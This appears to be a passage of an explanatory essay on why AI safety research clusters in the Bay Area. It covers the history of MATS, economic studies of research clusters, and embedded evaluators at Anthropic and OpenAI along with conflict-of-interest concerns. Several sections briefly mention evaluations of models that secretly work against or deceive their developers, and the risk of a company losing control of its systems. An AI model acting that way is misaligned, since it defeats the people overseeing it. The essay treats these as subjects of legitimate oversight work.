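Stanford's best-known AI institute mostly describes its work in other terms. The Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) funds research across the university, runs a training camp on AI for congressional staff and publishes the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* mentions centres for foundation models, the digital economy, the science of intelligence and technology for ageing at home, none of which has "safety" in its name. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.)

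Some of the work would count as safety research elsewhere. Percy Liang directs the Center for Research on Foundation Models. According to his Stanford HAI profile, he currently aims to make these models more accessible through open source and easier to understand through rigorous testing. A profile by Schmidt Sciences, one of his funders, has much the same description under the heading "AI Safety Science".

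People also move between Stanford and the labs. Azalia Mirhoseini worked on Claude's reliability at Anthropic and is now a Stanford professor. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former Stanford law professor and California Supreme Court justice, left a research centre at Stanford for Anthropic in August 2026. He had already served as a trustee of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust for part of that year, according to Social Science Space's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

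### How MATS left Stanford

Students at Berkeley have their own AI safety group, but the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which began under Stanford's name, has had far more influence on the field. The organisers of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which studies threats such as pandemics and nuclear war alongside AI, started MATS in late 2021 to train people who had finished an introductory course to become researchers.

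The organizers found the first participants through a reading course run from Cambridge, England. That December, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative said that the scholars worked ten hours a week for six weeks, and that each rewrote and extended an existing piece of alignment research. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, was the only mentor and decided who could go on to two months of original research. Open Philanthropy supported the pilot with three grants totalling $195,000.

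Ryan Kidd, an Australian physicist who had run an effective altruism group at his university, was one of the five people in the pilot. He told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that he visited the organisers in Berkeley and gave them so many suggestions that they asked him to help with the next round. The founders soon left. One of them, Oliver Zhang, left to start the Center for AI Safety with Hendrycks. Kidd and Christian Smith took over MATS and still run it.

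The second MATS round, in the summer of 2022, had at least six mentors and ended with eight weeks in Berkeley. The organisers at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative wrote in their call for applicants that scholars who shared housing and offices in the first round had worked well together. Scholars could earn a total of $22,000, plus accommodation. Open Philanthropy gave just over $1 million for this round, partly to connect scholars with Berkeley's alignment researchers. By the time of a later grant of about $2.6 million, MATS had a different partner, the charity AI Safety Support.

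MATS is now an independent nonprofit that runs three fellowships a year, mainly in Berkeley and London, according to MATS (2026). It trained more than 450 researchers in its first three and a half years. MATS reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security and that 10% co-founded an organisation in the field. Applicants already wanted such careers, so these figures don't show how many people MATS brought into the field.

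Stanford was the first host institution for MATS, but the recruits came from a British course, the money came from a San Francisco funder, and the organisers chose Berkeley for its researchers. Within a year of the pilot, Stanford had little influence on where the programme took place.

### Would there be a hub without the universities?

Universities employ a small part of the Bay Area's safety researchers. According to McAleese's figures, CHAI, Steinhardt's group, Song's group and the Stanford centre together have 44 people, or 17% of the region's 260. Without the Stanford centre, the share is 10%.

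Running large models is so expensive that many researchers outside industry can't do advanced safety research, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*. The nonprofit, which a Berkeley graduate founded, lends out its own computers for free, and its users include professors at Berkeley and Stanford.

Counting only university employees understates the universities' contribution, because most of the people they train leave. FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety, Transluce and MATS have another 55 safety staff, and each began with people from one of the two universities or under its name. Including them raises the share to 38%, and also including the Alignment Research Center and METR, because of Christiano's doctorate, raises it to about half.

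That count is generous, since a founder's degree doesn't prove that the university caused the founding. Some students were committed to AI safety before they arrived. Filan had already worked on whether an AI would rewrite its own goals, and people like him may have chosen Berkeley partly because other safety researchers lived there. Shah is a better example of what a university can do. He came to Berkeley to study how computers can write programs, became convinced that AI safety mattered, and moved to CHAI in his fourth year. An organisation that only hired people who already cared about AI risk would have missed him. He then joined London-based Google DeepMind.

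Other universities with strong AI departments have not produced a comparable hub. Cornell and Michigan provided half of CHAI's founding investigators, but neither Ithaca nor Ann Arbor became a centre of safety research. The comparison is imperfect because the founding grant went to Berkeley. MIT has Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop CHAI's central ideas, but Boston has far fewer safety researchers than the Bay Area.

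Stanford shares almost all of Berkeley's advantages. It has a leading computer science department, it is close to technology companies and donors, and its students started MATS. But few safety nonprofits have settled around Palo Alto. Berkeley had MIRI and the rationalist community about five years before Russell opened CHAI. One or two committed professors can support a research group at almost any university, but Berkeley graduates who wanted to work on AI risk could also find colleagues and employers without leaving town.

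## What economics knows about clusters of researchers

Besides sparing a graduate a move, living near colleagues and employers may make the research better or faster. Economists call the productivity gains from working near many others in the same field agglomeration economies. Their evidence comes from studies of inventors, doctors, physicists and economists rather than AI safety researchers, so its relevance here depends on how closely those fields resemble AI safety.

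### Sharing, matching and learning

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the economist Alfred Marshall gave three reasons why firms in the same trade so often set up in the same district. Skilled workers gathered where there were many employers, specialised suppliers followed, and knowledge of the trade passed between firms as if it were "in the air".

Duranton and Puga (2003), in *Micro-foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies*, grouped the theories by whether the gain comes from sharing, matching or learning. Marshall's list covers what firms get from a cluster, and a single mechanism can provide several of those benefits. For example, a bigger city can improve a firm's match with workers, suppliers or ideas.

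Sharing means splitting the cost of something too large for one user. If an office and events team costs $300,000 a year, that is $30,000 per researcher when ten people use it and $3,000 when a hundred do. Several of Berkeley's safety nonprofits have fewer than ten researchers, so together they can have facilities that none could afford alone. Computing power is also expensive, but researchers can rent it over the internet from anywhere, so it gives them little reason to live near each other.

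Matching means finding the right person or job. A nonprofit that needs someone who understands both interpretability and computer security is more likely to find that person among 260 local researchers than among ten. A large local market also gives workers some insurance, because if a project in Berkeley loses its grant, its staff can look for another job in the field without moving.

Learning happens largely through knowledge spillovers, in which people pick up useful knowledge without buying it. A researcher might mention a plan at lunch and hear that someone at the table tried it last year and gave up. People rarely publish failed experiments, so that conversation could save the researcher two months. Newcomers also learn which problems are worth working on by watching how experienced researchers choose.

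Puga (2009), in *The magnitude and causes of agglomeration economies*, thought that economists had good models of sharing and matching but did not understand learning in cities well enough. Learning is probably the most important of the three for research, and most studies since then have been attempts to measure it.

### Sorting

Researchers in a hub may also produce more simply because productive people move there, which economists call sorting. In that case, the same researchers would have done equally well anywhere.

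Suppose strong researchers write four good papers a year and other researchers write two, wherever they live. If 80% of the people in the hub are strong, the hub averages 3.6 papers a person (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2). If 30% of the people elsewhere are strong, they average 2.6. The hub's average is 38% higher, even though working there makes no one more productive.

AI safety surely involves a lot of sorting. Mentors choose the scholars whom MATS brings to Berkeley, and others who move there, like CFAR's alumni, were probably already committed. So the output of Bay Area researchers can't show how much the Bay Area helps them.

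Economists try to remove the effect of sorting by tracking the same person across moves. This helps, but leading employers tend to make offers to people whose careers are already improving, so those people might have improved without moving. Better evidence comes from changes in researchers' surroundings that they didn't choose, such as the closure of a building or the death of a colleague.

### How much a larger cluster adds

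The best-known recent estimate comes from Enrico Moretti, an economist at UC Berkeley. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), he used American patents filed between 1971 and 2007 and defined a cluster as all the inventors in one field and one city. For the most productive tenth of inventors, he compared how many patents each produced in a year with the size of their cluster. He controlled for lasting differences between inventors, firms and cities. Some of the inventors moved between clusters during the period.

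Moretti's main estimate is an elasticity of 0.0676. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another, so an inventor in a cluster that is 1% larger produces about 0.07% more patents. For larger changes, the formula is:

output per person, after ÷ before = (cluster size, after ÷ before)^0.0676

If the cluster doubles, output per person is multiplied by 2^0.0676 = 1.048, a 4.8% increase. If it grows tenfold, the factor is 10^0.0676 = 1.168, a 16.8% increase. Moretti's standard error of about 0.014 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.095 for the exponent.

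| Elasticity | Gain per person if the cluster doubles | Gain per person if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (low end of the range) | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| 0.0676 (Moretti's estimate) | 4.8% | 16.8% |
| 0.095 (high end of the range) | 6.8% | 24.5% |

The Bay Area has about 260 technical AI safety researchers, 2.2 times as many as London, which has about 120. If larger clusters cause the extra output, and safety researchers respond to cluster size as top inventors do, a researcher who moved from London to the Bay Area would become roughly 5% more productive. Someone who moved there from a city with 13 safety researchers would gain roughly 22%.

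Moretti also studied what happened in Rochester, New York, when its cluster shrank. Kodak, the city's main high-tech employer, collapsed after 1996 as digital cameras replaced film, and the number of inventors in the city roughly halved. Moretti looked at inventors there who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography. By 2007 their output had fallen by about a fifth compared with that of inventors in other cities.

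This seems like strong support, but the fall is suspiciously large. With an elasticity of 0.0676, halving a cluster should reduce each remaining inventor's productivity by less than 5%. Losing a cluster may hurt productivity more than gaining one helps. It is at least as likely that the collapse of Rochester's largest employer hurt the other inventors in ways that had little to do with losing colleagues, such as by damaging local suppliers and investment.

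### Wiebe's corrections

Coefficient Giving funds work on housing policy as well as AI safety, and Moretti's article was its main evidence that larger technology clusters produce more innovation. Coefficient Giving hired the economist Michael Wiebe to do a small extension of the article. Wiebe wrote in *Moretti replication published in AER* that he found more problems the longer he looked, and ended up with ten. The American Economic Review, which had published Moretti's article, published his criticism in July 2026.

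Wiebe (2026), a comment on Moretti's article, focuses on the two tests that Moretti used to argue that cluster size causes patenting. One test, meant to detect sorting, tracked inventors for five years before and after a move. If larger clusters help, inventors should produce more after moving to one, and the largest increases in cluster size should bring the largest gains. But Moretti's model did not use the change in cluster size that came from moving. When Wiebe used it, he found no effect. He added that the patent data may misclassify some moves, which would make a real effect harder to see.

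The other test was meant to rule out outside causes, such as a local subsidy that attracts inventors and also pays for more research. Moretti predicted each cluster's growth from changes in the number of inventors in other cities. His code was supposed to subtract last year's figure for a city from this year's, but the data were not sorted by city, so it subtracted one city's figure from another's. With the correct subtraction, the result was no longer statistically significant.

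So inventors in larger clusters do produce more patents on average, but it is no longer clear that cluster size is the cause. The elasticity of 0.0676 is best treated as a guess about the size of the effect, if there is one.

Wiebe's appendix has other results that matter for a small field. Moretti's program produced a slightly different dataset each time it ran, and a stable version lowers the main elasticity to 0.0588. Moretti had reported about the same elasticity in small and large clusters. After correcting another error, Wiebe got 0.019 for the smallest quarter of clusters and 0.143 for the largest. By these estimates, doubling a cluster's size would raise each top inventor's output by about 1% in the smallest quarter and about 10% in the largest.

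The less productive 90% of inventors had an elasticity of −0.035, so they produced slightly fewer patents in larger clusters. Wiebe suggests that they may suffer from crowding. The split between top inventors and the rest needs some caution, though, because Moretti defined the top tenth by how many patents they produced over their careers, so an inventor who did well because of a good location is more likely to be in the top group.

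Wiebe also reversed one of Moretti's findings about patent quality. Moretti had reported that inventors in larger clusters received more citations per patent. Many patents receive no citations, and zero has no logarithm, so he had added 0.00001 before taking logarithms. As a result, going from no citations to one counts for more than twice as much as going from one to a hundred. Using a method that avoids this problem, Wiebe found that doubling a cluster's size is associated with about 5% fewer citations per patent. Larger clusters may produce more patents partly because companies there file weak ones for use in lawsuits.

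### Firms or cities

Researchers may benefit mainly from peers who work for the same employer. In *Innovation Spillovers Within Firms and Within Cities* (2026), Jin, Kermani, McQuade and Yang tested this with the job histories and patents of more than 500,000 inventors. Unlike Moretti's data, the job histories show where inventors worked even in years when they filed no patents.

A firm with 10% more inventors produced 2.2% more citation-weighted patents per inventor. That elasticity is more than three times Moretti's. The benefit came from colleagues in the same field, and inventors in other fields added little or nothing. Having more non-inventor staff was associated with lower output.

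The number of inventors at other firms in the city mattered much less. At first, doubling it appeared to go with about 23% more output per inventor. This fell to about 9% when the economists compared each inventor with the same inventor in other years. When they also allowed for lasting differences between firms, it became −5%, which they could not distinguish from zero. Jin and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent city effect comes from sorting, meaning that productive inventors and productive firms choose the same cities. However, they could match only a third of inventors to a job history, and they note that cities can have other benefits, such as a larger pool of skilled workers.

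Three months earlier, Murata and Nakajima (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Marshall meets Bartik*. They found that when top inventors arrived, local inventors produced more patents, including those who did not work for the same organisation as the newcomers and had never shared a patent with them. They used differences in state taxes to help predict where top inventors would go, because a tax cut can attract people without itself giving anyone new ideas.

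The two results can both be right, because Jin and colleagues counted all the inventors in a city, while Murata and Nakajima looked at the arrival of top inventors. A few exceptional people might help everyone around them even if having more inventors does not. For AI safety, this would mean that the Bay Area's advantage depends more on the quality of its researchers than on their number. The disagreement is too recent to settle.

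### Meeting new collaborators

There is much better evidence that physical closeness leads people to work together. Asbestos removal at the Jussieu science campus in Paris, which began in 1997, forced labs to move in five waves over 17 years. Labs often had little notice or influence over where they went, so many got neighbours they had not chosen. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, used these moves to study how new neighbours affect research.

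Becoming neighbours made two labs 3.5 times as likely to do joint research. Most of the increase came from labs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other, for example because their members went to different conferences. Neighbouring labs that later moved apart were no less likely to collaborate. Collaboration based only on convenience should have faded with distance, so the hard part seems to be finding a good collaborator, which only has to happen once.

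Neighbouring labs that collaborated were also 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter, but they took on more weak projects too. Catalini attributes both effects to closeness, which makes a project easier to carry out. Researchers can put more effort into good ideas, and can also try ideas that would not have been worth a trip across town.

Neighbouring labs gradually became more alike in the topics they studied and the literature they cited, and labs that moved apart became less alike. Proximity therefore influences what people work on as well as how much they produce. The economist Robert Solow said that having an office near Paul Samuelson's drew him away from statistics and towards mainstream economics. Both later won Nobel prizes, but if everyone in a field drifts towards the same questions, the field may miss others.

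Even a short meeting can affect whether researchers collaborate. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues ran an experiment at Harvard Medical School in 2012, described in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. About 400 researchers who wanted to apply for a medical imaging grant had to attend one of three evening events. The economists assigned them at random to rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people, where they spent 90 minutes looking at one another's posters. Everyone later received a booklet with the contact details and posters of all the participants, so pairs from the same room differed from other pairs mainly in having met.

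Two people in different rooms had a 0.16% chance of applying for a grant together. Sharing a room raised this to 0.28%, an increase of 75%. The effect was about a third as large as that of working in the same hospital, even though people shared a room for only an hour and a half. It amounted to one extra joint application for every 830 or so pairs who shared a room. Each of the twelve rooms had around 540 pairs, so the three evenings probably produced about eight extra partnerships. The estimate is imprecise, and it counts applications rather than discoveries.

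Boudreau and colleagues found the largest effect among researchers in the same clinical area, so their experiment gives little support to the idea that mixing people from distant fields is especially fruitful. Catalini, by contrast, found the largest effect among labs that were less likely to know each other. In both studies, though, people who worked within a few miles of each other had missed collaborators they would have liked to work with, so living in the same city is evidently not enough for them to meet.

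The Bay Area itself provides evidence about chance encounters. In *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022) used smartphone locations from 2016 and 2017 to track about 50,000 workers at companies with patents. All worked within 50 miles of Stanford, an area that includes San Francisco and Oakland. The economists counted two workers as meeting if their phones were in the same place at the same time, then checked whether companies whose workers met more often also cited each other's patents more.

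Companies that want to learn from each other arrange meetings, so meetings and citations would be correlated even if nobody learned anything at the meetings. To get around this, Atkin and colleagues looked at neighbouring companies in unrelated industries. If the neighbours' workers often crossed paths, perhaps because they used the same cafés or train stations, then workers at the companies being studied probably did too, whether or not they wanted to learn from each other. The researchers also excluded meetings close to either workplace. They estimated that a quarter fewer meetings would mean about 8% fewer citations between companies, and that if a quarter of office workers worked from home, meetings would fall by 17% and citations by about 5%.

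This is good evidence that knowledge moves between Bay Area companies when their workers meet, but weaker evidence that anyone becomes more productive as a result. A citation shows only that an inventor or lawyer knew about an earlier patent, so knowledge could flow freely between companies even though Jin and colleagues find almost no gain in output from having more inventors at other firms.

### Losing colleagues, and the fading of elite departments

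If being near excellent researchers makes people much more productive, losing those colleagues should make them noticeably less so. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome academics, including some of the world's best scientists, from German universities. Some departments lost many members, while others lost none. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), the economist Fabian Waldinger followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed.

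He found no evidence that scientists who lost colleagues became less productive than those who didn't, even when the colleagues were among the most eminent. This is hard to explain if learning from nearby colleagues matters greatly. The 1930s were an unusual time to do research in Germany, and scientists then worked in teams less than they do now, so the result may not apply fully to a modern lab. But the dismissals had nothing to do with how productive the remaining scientists were about to become, so this is a cleaner test than following scientists who chose to move.

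Students suffered from the loss of their professors, although established scientists could apparently manage without their colleagues. In an earlier study, *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger examined doctoral students in mathematics whose departments lost professors. A fall of one standard deviation in professor quality lowered a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of eventually becoming a full professor by 10.

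In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied deaths instead of dismissals. They looked at the co-authors of 112 leading life scientists who died while still active. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss was larger for co-authors whose research was closer to the dead scientist's, and depended much less on whether the two had worked in the same place.

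Distance may also matter less than it used to. *Are Elite Universities Losing Their Competitive Edge?* (Kim, Morse and Zingales, 2009) followed economics and finance professors as they moved between American universities. In the 1970s, joining one of the top 25 departments made a professor considerably more productive. This advantage shrank in the 1980s and disappeared in the 1990s. Elite departments still had the most productive professors, but by then this was because they recruited people who were already productive.

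The three economists thought the likely cause was easier communication, which let professors elsewhere work with colleagues at the elite universities without taking jobs there. Economists mostly need data, a computer and people to argue with, and they share drafts freely long before publication. Much AI safety research is similar, but research that depends on a company's unreleased models also requires permission to use them, which easier communication doesn't provide.

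### How far the evidence applies to AI safety

The size of the AI safety cluster depends on whom its researchers learn from. The Bay Area has about 260 technical safety researchers by a narrow count, but roughly 98,000 technology workers with AI skills. If safety researchers learn mostly from one another, Wiebe's figures for small clusters are more relevant, and doubling the group would make almost no difference to each member's output. If they also learn from the engineers around them, they belong to one of the largest clusters in the world, and Wiebe found the strongest link between size and output in the largest clusters. An interpretability researcher, who needs to know how people build and train models, probably gains more from those engineers than a theoretical alignment researcher does.

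Safety researchers also publish openly, often on forums and before their work is finished. This weakens the case for living nearby, since a researcher in Prague can read the same post on the same day. But the near-absence of a city effect among inventors may understate what safety researchers gain from one another, because companies with patents have good reasons to keep their engineers from talking to rivals, whereas a Berkeley nonprofit usually wants others to copy its methods. People at different nonprofits may behave more like coworkers at the same firm, and Jin and colleagues found large gains within firms.

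Newcomers probably gain the most from being in a hub. The students Waldinger studied needed good professors nearby, and a new safety researcher has fewer contacts to rely on from a distance and less idea of what is worth doing. Wiebe's negative figure for less productive inventors points the other way, but most of those inventors were not trainees, and being one of many inventors in a city is different from having a mentor. Training in a hub is therefore easier to justify than spending a career there. The Paris labs kept collaborating after they moved apart, so someone who spends a few months in Berkeley may keep much of the benefit after leaving.

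An established researcher who already has collaborators would probably gain little from joining a larger cluster. Moving from London to the Bay Area might raise their output by 0–5%, not counting any benefit from being near particular labs or funders. The lower end of that range comes from the null results and the upper end from Moretti's estimate. The gain could be larger for someone who would otherwise work alone.

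Patents are a poor measure of what safety researchers are trying to achieve. A patent at least has some commercial value to its owner, but ten papers on a method that no lab uses may do less good than one conversation that changes how a lab tests its models. A hub could therefore be worth much more than its effect on the number of papers, or less if neighbours drift towards the same topics and duplicate one another's work. Citations wouldn't reveal this duplication, since people who work on the same problem cite each other anyway.

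Companies keep paying the higher wages and rents of expensive cities, and economists often infer from this that workers there are more productive. A company that got nothing in return would lose business to competitors elsewhere. This inference doesn't work for an AI safety nonprofit funded by donations, which can stay in Berkeley for as long as its donors are willing to pay, whether or not the location improves its research. It may stay because of lock-in, or because its staff like living there.

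## What being near the frontier labs gives safety researchers

In AI safety, a few companies own the most capable models and decide who may examine them, which studies of inventors and academics don't account for. Two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are in San Francisco. Researchers who live nearby may find it easier to get access to unreleased models and internal data, hear what the labs are doing, influence the labs' decisions, and change jobs between labs and nonprofits. But a lab can give model access to a researcher in another country and refuse it to one nearby, so living near the labs may help with only some of these things.

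### Testing models from a distance

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company gave early versions of its o3 model to METR in Berkeley, the British and American governments' AI institutes, and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists a similar July 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers can do this kind of work over the internet by sending prompts to a model on the lab's computers.

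Labs can also share internal documents remotely. In spring 2026 METR reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risks from its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists some of the private evidence, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of an earlier report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could have sent all of this to reviewers outside the Bay Area.

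The British government announced a San Francisco office for its AI institute in May 2024, which suggests it thought distance mattered. Little public information exists about what became of the office, so it is unclear whether being closer helped. The institute was receiving early models from OpenAI by 2025, but a government can get a lab's attention in ways that a small nonprofit can't. Apollo Research is therefore a better example of what an organisation can do from London.

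Being near a frontier lab is a reason to live in London as well as in the Bay Area. The Bay Area has more labs, but a researcher who wants to work with Google DeepMind's London teams would be far from them in Berkeley.

Researchers can do some work without a lab's permission. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model, retrain it or study its internals. This is enough for much interpretability research and many experiments on training methods. But published weights don't show how a company tested a model before release, or what it is doing with stronger models it hasn't released. METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing the risks of its open-weight gpt-oss models before the company released them in August 2025.

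### Embedded evaluators

Since the autumn of 2026, embedded evaluators have had the deepest access. They are outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team such access. It had promised this in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had followed with a similar promise.

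Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories set beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

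By the time of the announcement, METR staff had been working at Anthropic for nine weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

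OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026) described their assignments in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will investigate whether models might secretly work against their developers. Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work.

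Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms, and the table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, with no fixed end in Anthropic's original promise | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
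| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests and records |
| What the lab can have removed | Sensitive information in set categories | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models |
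| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether they can see anything beyond what the two sides have agreed. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Like METR, Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

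NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out that these terms fall short of the "employee level" access Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its own access was "not comparable" to an employee's. The two organisations plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Embedded evaluators have to work at the lab's office at least some of the time, probably more for security than because the research demands it. A lab that worries about leaks will more readily let someone read training records on a company computer in its office than send the records elsewhere. Evaluators don't have to live in the Bay Area, though, because someone from London can spend six weeks or even four months in San Francisco and then go home.

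Three of OpenAI's four assessors are from the Bay Area. This is weak evidence that local groups have an advantage. The region has 43% of the field's technical staff, so four assessors drawn at random would include at least three from there about one time in five. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Massachusetts, and Accenture, a consulting company headquartered in Dublin. METR's location may have helped it get employee-like access, but it had also been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year.

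### What researchers hear informally

A researcher who regularly meets lab employees may learn that a lab has already solved a problem, or has stopped using the technique the researcher is studying, which could save months of work. Atkin and colleagues' study of smartphone locations suggests that knowledge passes between Bay Area companies when their workers meet, but nobody has measured this for safety researchers and labs. Lab employees also have to keep secrets, and the most useful information is often confidential.

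Even embedded evaluators can't freely publish what they hear. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. The conversations can still help evaluators decide where to look.

Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, wrote in its planning notes that METR was "thinking about moving" to offices very near the major labs, in the city's financial district. The notes don't give METR's reasons. At 45 minutes each way, someone in Berkeley who visits a San Francisco lab twice a week spends three hours a week travelling, and someone who works there every weekday spends seven and a half. A move would clearly help staff embedded at the labs. For everyone else at METR, the main gain would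 be chance meetings, which are hard to value.

### Influence on the labs' decisions

The clearest recent example of outside influence is METR's written review (2026), published in May 2026, of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed. The criticism was about reasoning and survey methods, and a careful reader anywhere could have made it from the same documents.

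Changing a report is much easier than changing what a lab builds. Joe Benton worked on Anthropic's safety team until late August 2026, closer to a lab's decisions than most outsiders will ever be. Yet his *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) describes safety researchers who want to do the right thing but feel that their companies are trapped in a race. If a company stops, less conscientious people may take its place, but if it continues, it may take part in enormous harm. Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier lab to underinvest in safety.

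This is the account of one person who had just chosen to leave, and people who stay may have more influence than Benton thought he had. But if competition limits what the labs' own safety staff can achieve, outsiders will not gain much control over major decisions by working nearby.

### Moving between labs and nonprofits

Benton left to join METR. An AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, so Benton hoped to show that independent checks on these companies are possible. *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research at about the same time.

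Former lab employees know how a lab trains its models, which records it keeps and which questions its staff would find hard to answer. An outside evaluator would need months to learn this. Changing employers is easier in the Bay Area, since someone can leave a San Francisco lab for a Berkeley nonprofit without selling a house or asking a partner to change jobs. No one has published figures on how many people move in each direction, or how many would have refused a job in another city. Labs usually pay more than nonprofits, though the gap is smaller at METR than at most.

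Being near the labs seems to matter more for changing jobs than for testing models. But it also means that an evaluator's next employer may be the lab they are evaluating.

### Do close ties soften criticism?

Critics of the present arrangements think that evaluators are too close to the labs to judge them fairly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many evaluators have friends at the labs.
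2. Some evaluators have worked at a lab or may want to.
3. Evaluators depend on access that a lab can withdraw.
4. People criticise others less when they could lose a friend, a job or access by it.
5. So evaluators will tend to criticise the labs less than the evidence warrants.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared office that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic by that standard.

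Some evaluators also have job ties to the labs. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that someone who worked on METR's autumn assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, which METR disclosed. Evaluators also fill in a checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association to which several of them belong, but they only have to state whether anyone works for the lab at the same time, so METR could truthfully answer no. According to Bak-Coleman, METR researcher Tom Cunningham had recently left OpenAI when he worked on a report that covered it, and the checklist in that report did not mention his old job.

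Medical and scientific journals usually ask about past as well as present competing interests. *PNAS*, for example, treats a competing interest as relevant for 48 months. Under that rule, Benton would have to disclose his job at Anthropic in anything he submitted before about September 2030. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

A lab can also have financial ties to an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a news report that Mowshowitz cites, but Goodfire turned it down.

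No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally, but an embedded team depends on the company for desks, computers and access. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but those examiners work for a government, and a bank can't send them away because it dislikes their conclusions.

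Much less is known about whether these ties soften criticism. METR's record gives some reason to doubt that they do. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went further in November. The review agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use that July were low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR publicly disputed this safety judgement while its staff had desks at Anthropic, two months after Gyges wrote that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company.

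This is still limited evidence. Outsiders can't see criticisms that METR may have softened or left out. METR also agreed with Anthropic in both cases that the immediate danger was low, so it didn't ask the company to stop a project or delay a model. A harder test would be a case where an evaluator concluded that a lab should do something that would cost it billions of dollars. The best study would give the same evidence to evaluators with and without ties to a lab and compare their judgements, but no one has done this.

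Moving evaluators out of the Bay Area would weaken only some of their ties to the labs. They would probably have fewer friends at the labs, and changing jobs would be harder. But an evaluator in London depends on a lab's permission as much as one in Berkeley does.

### Could anyone check the labs without access?

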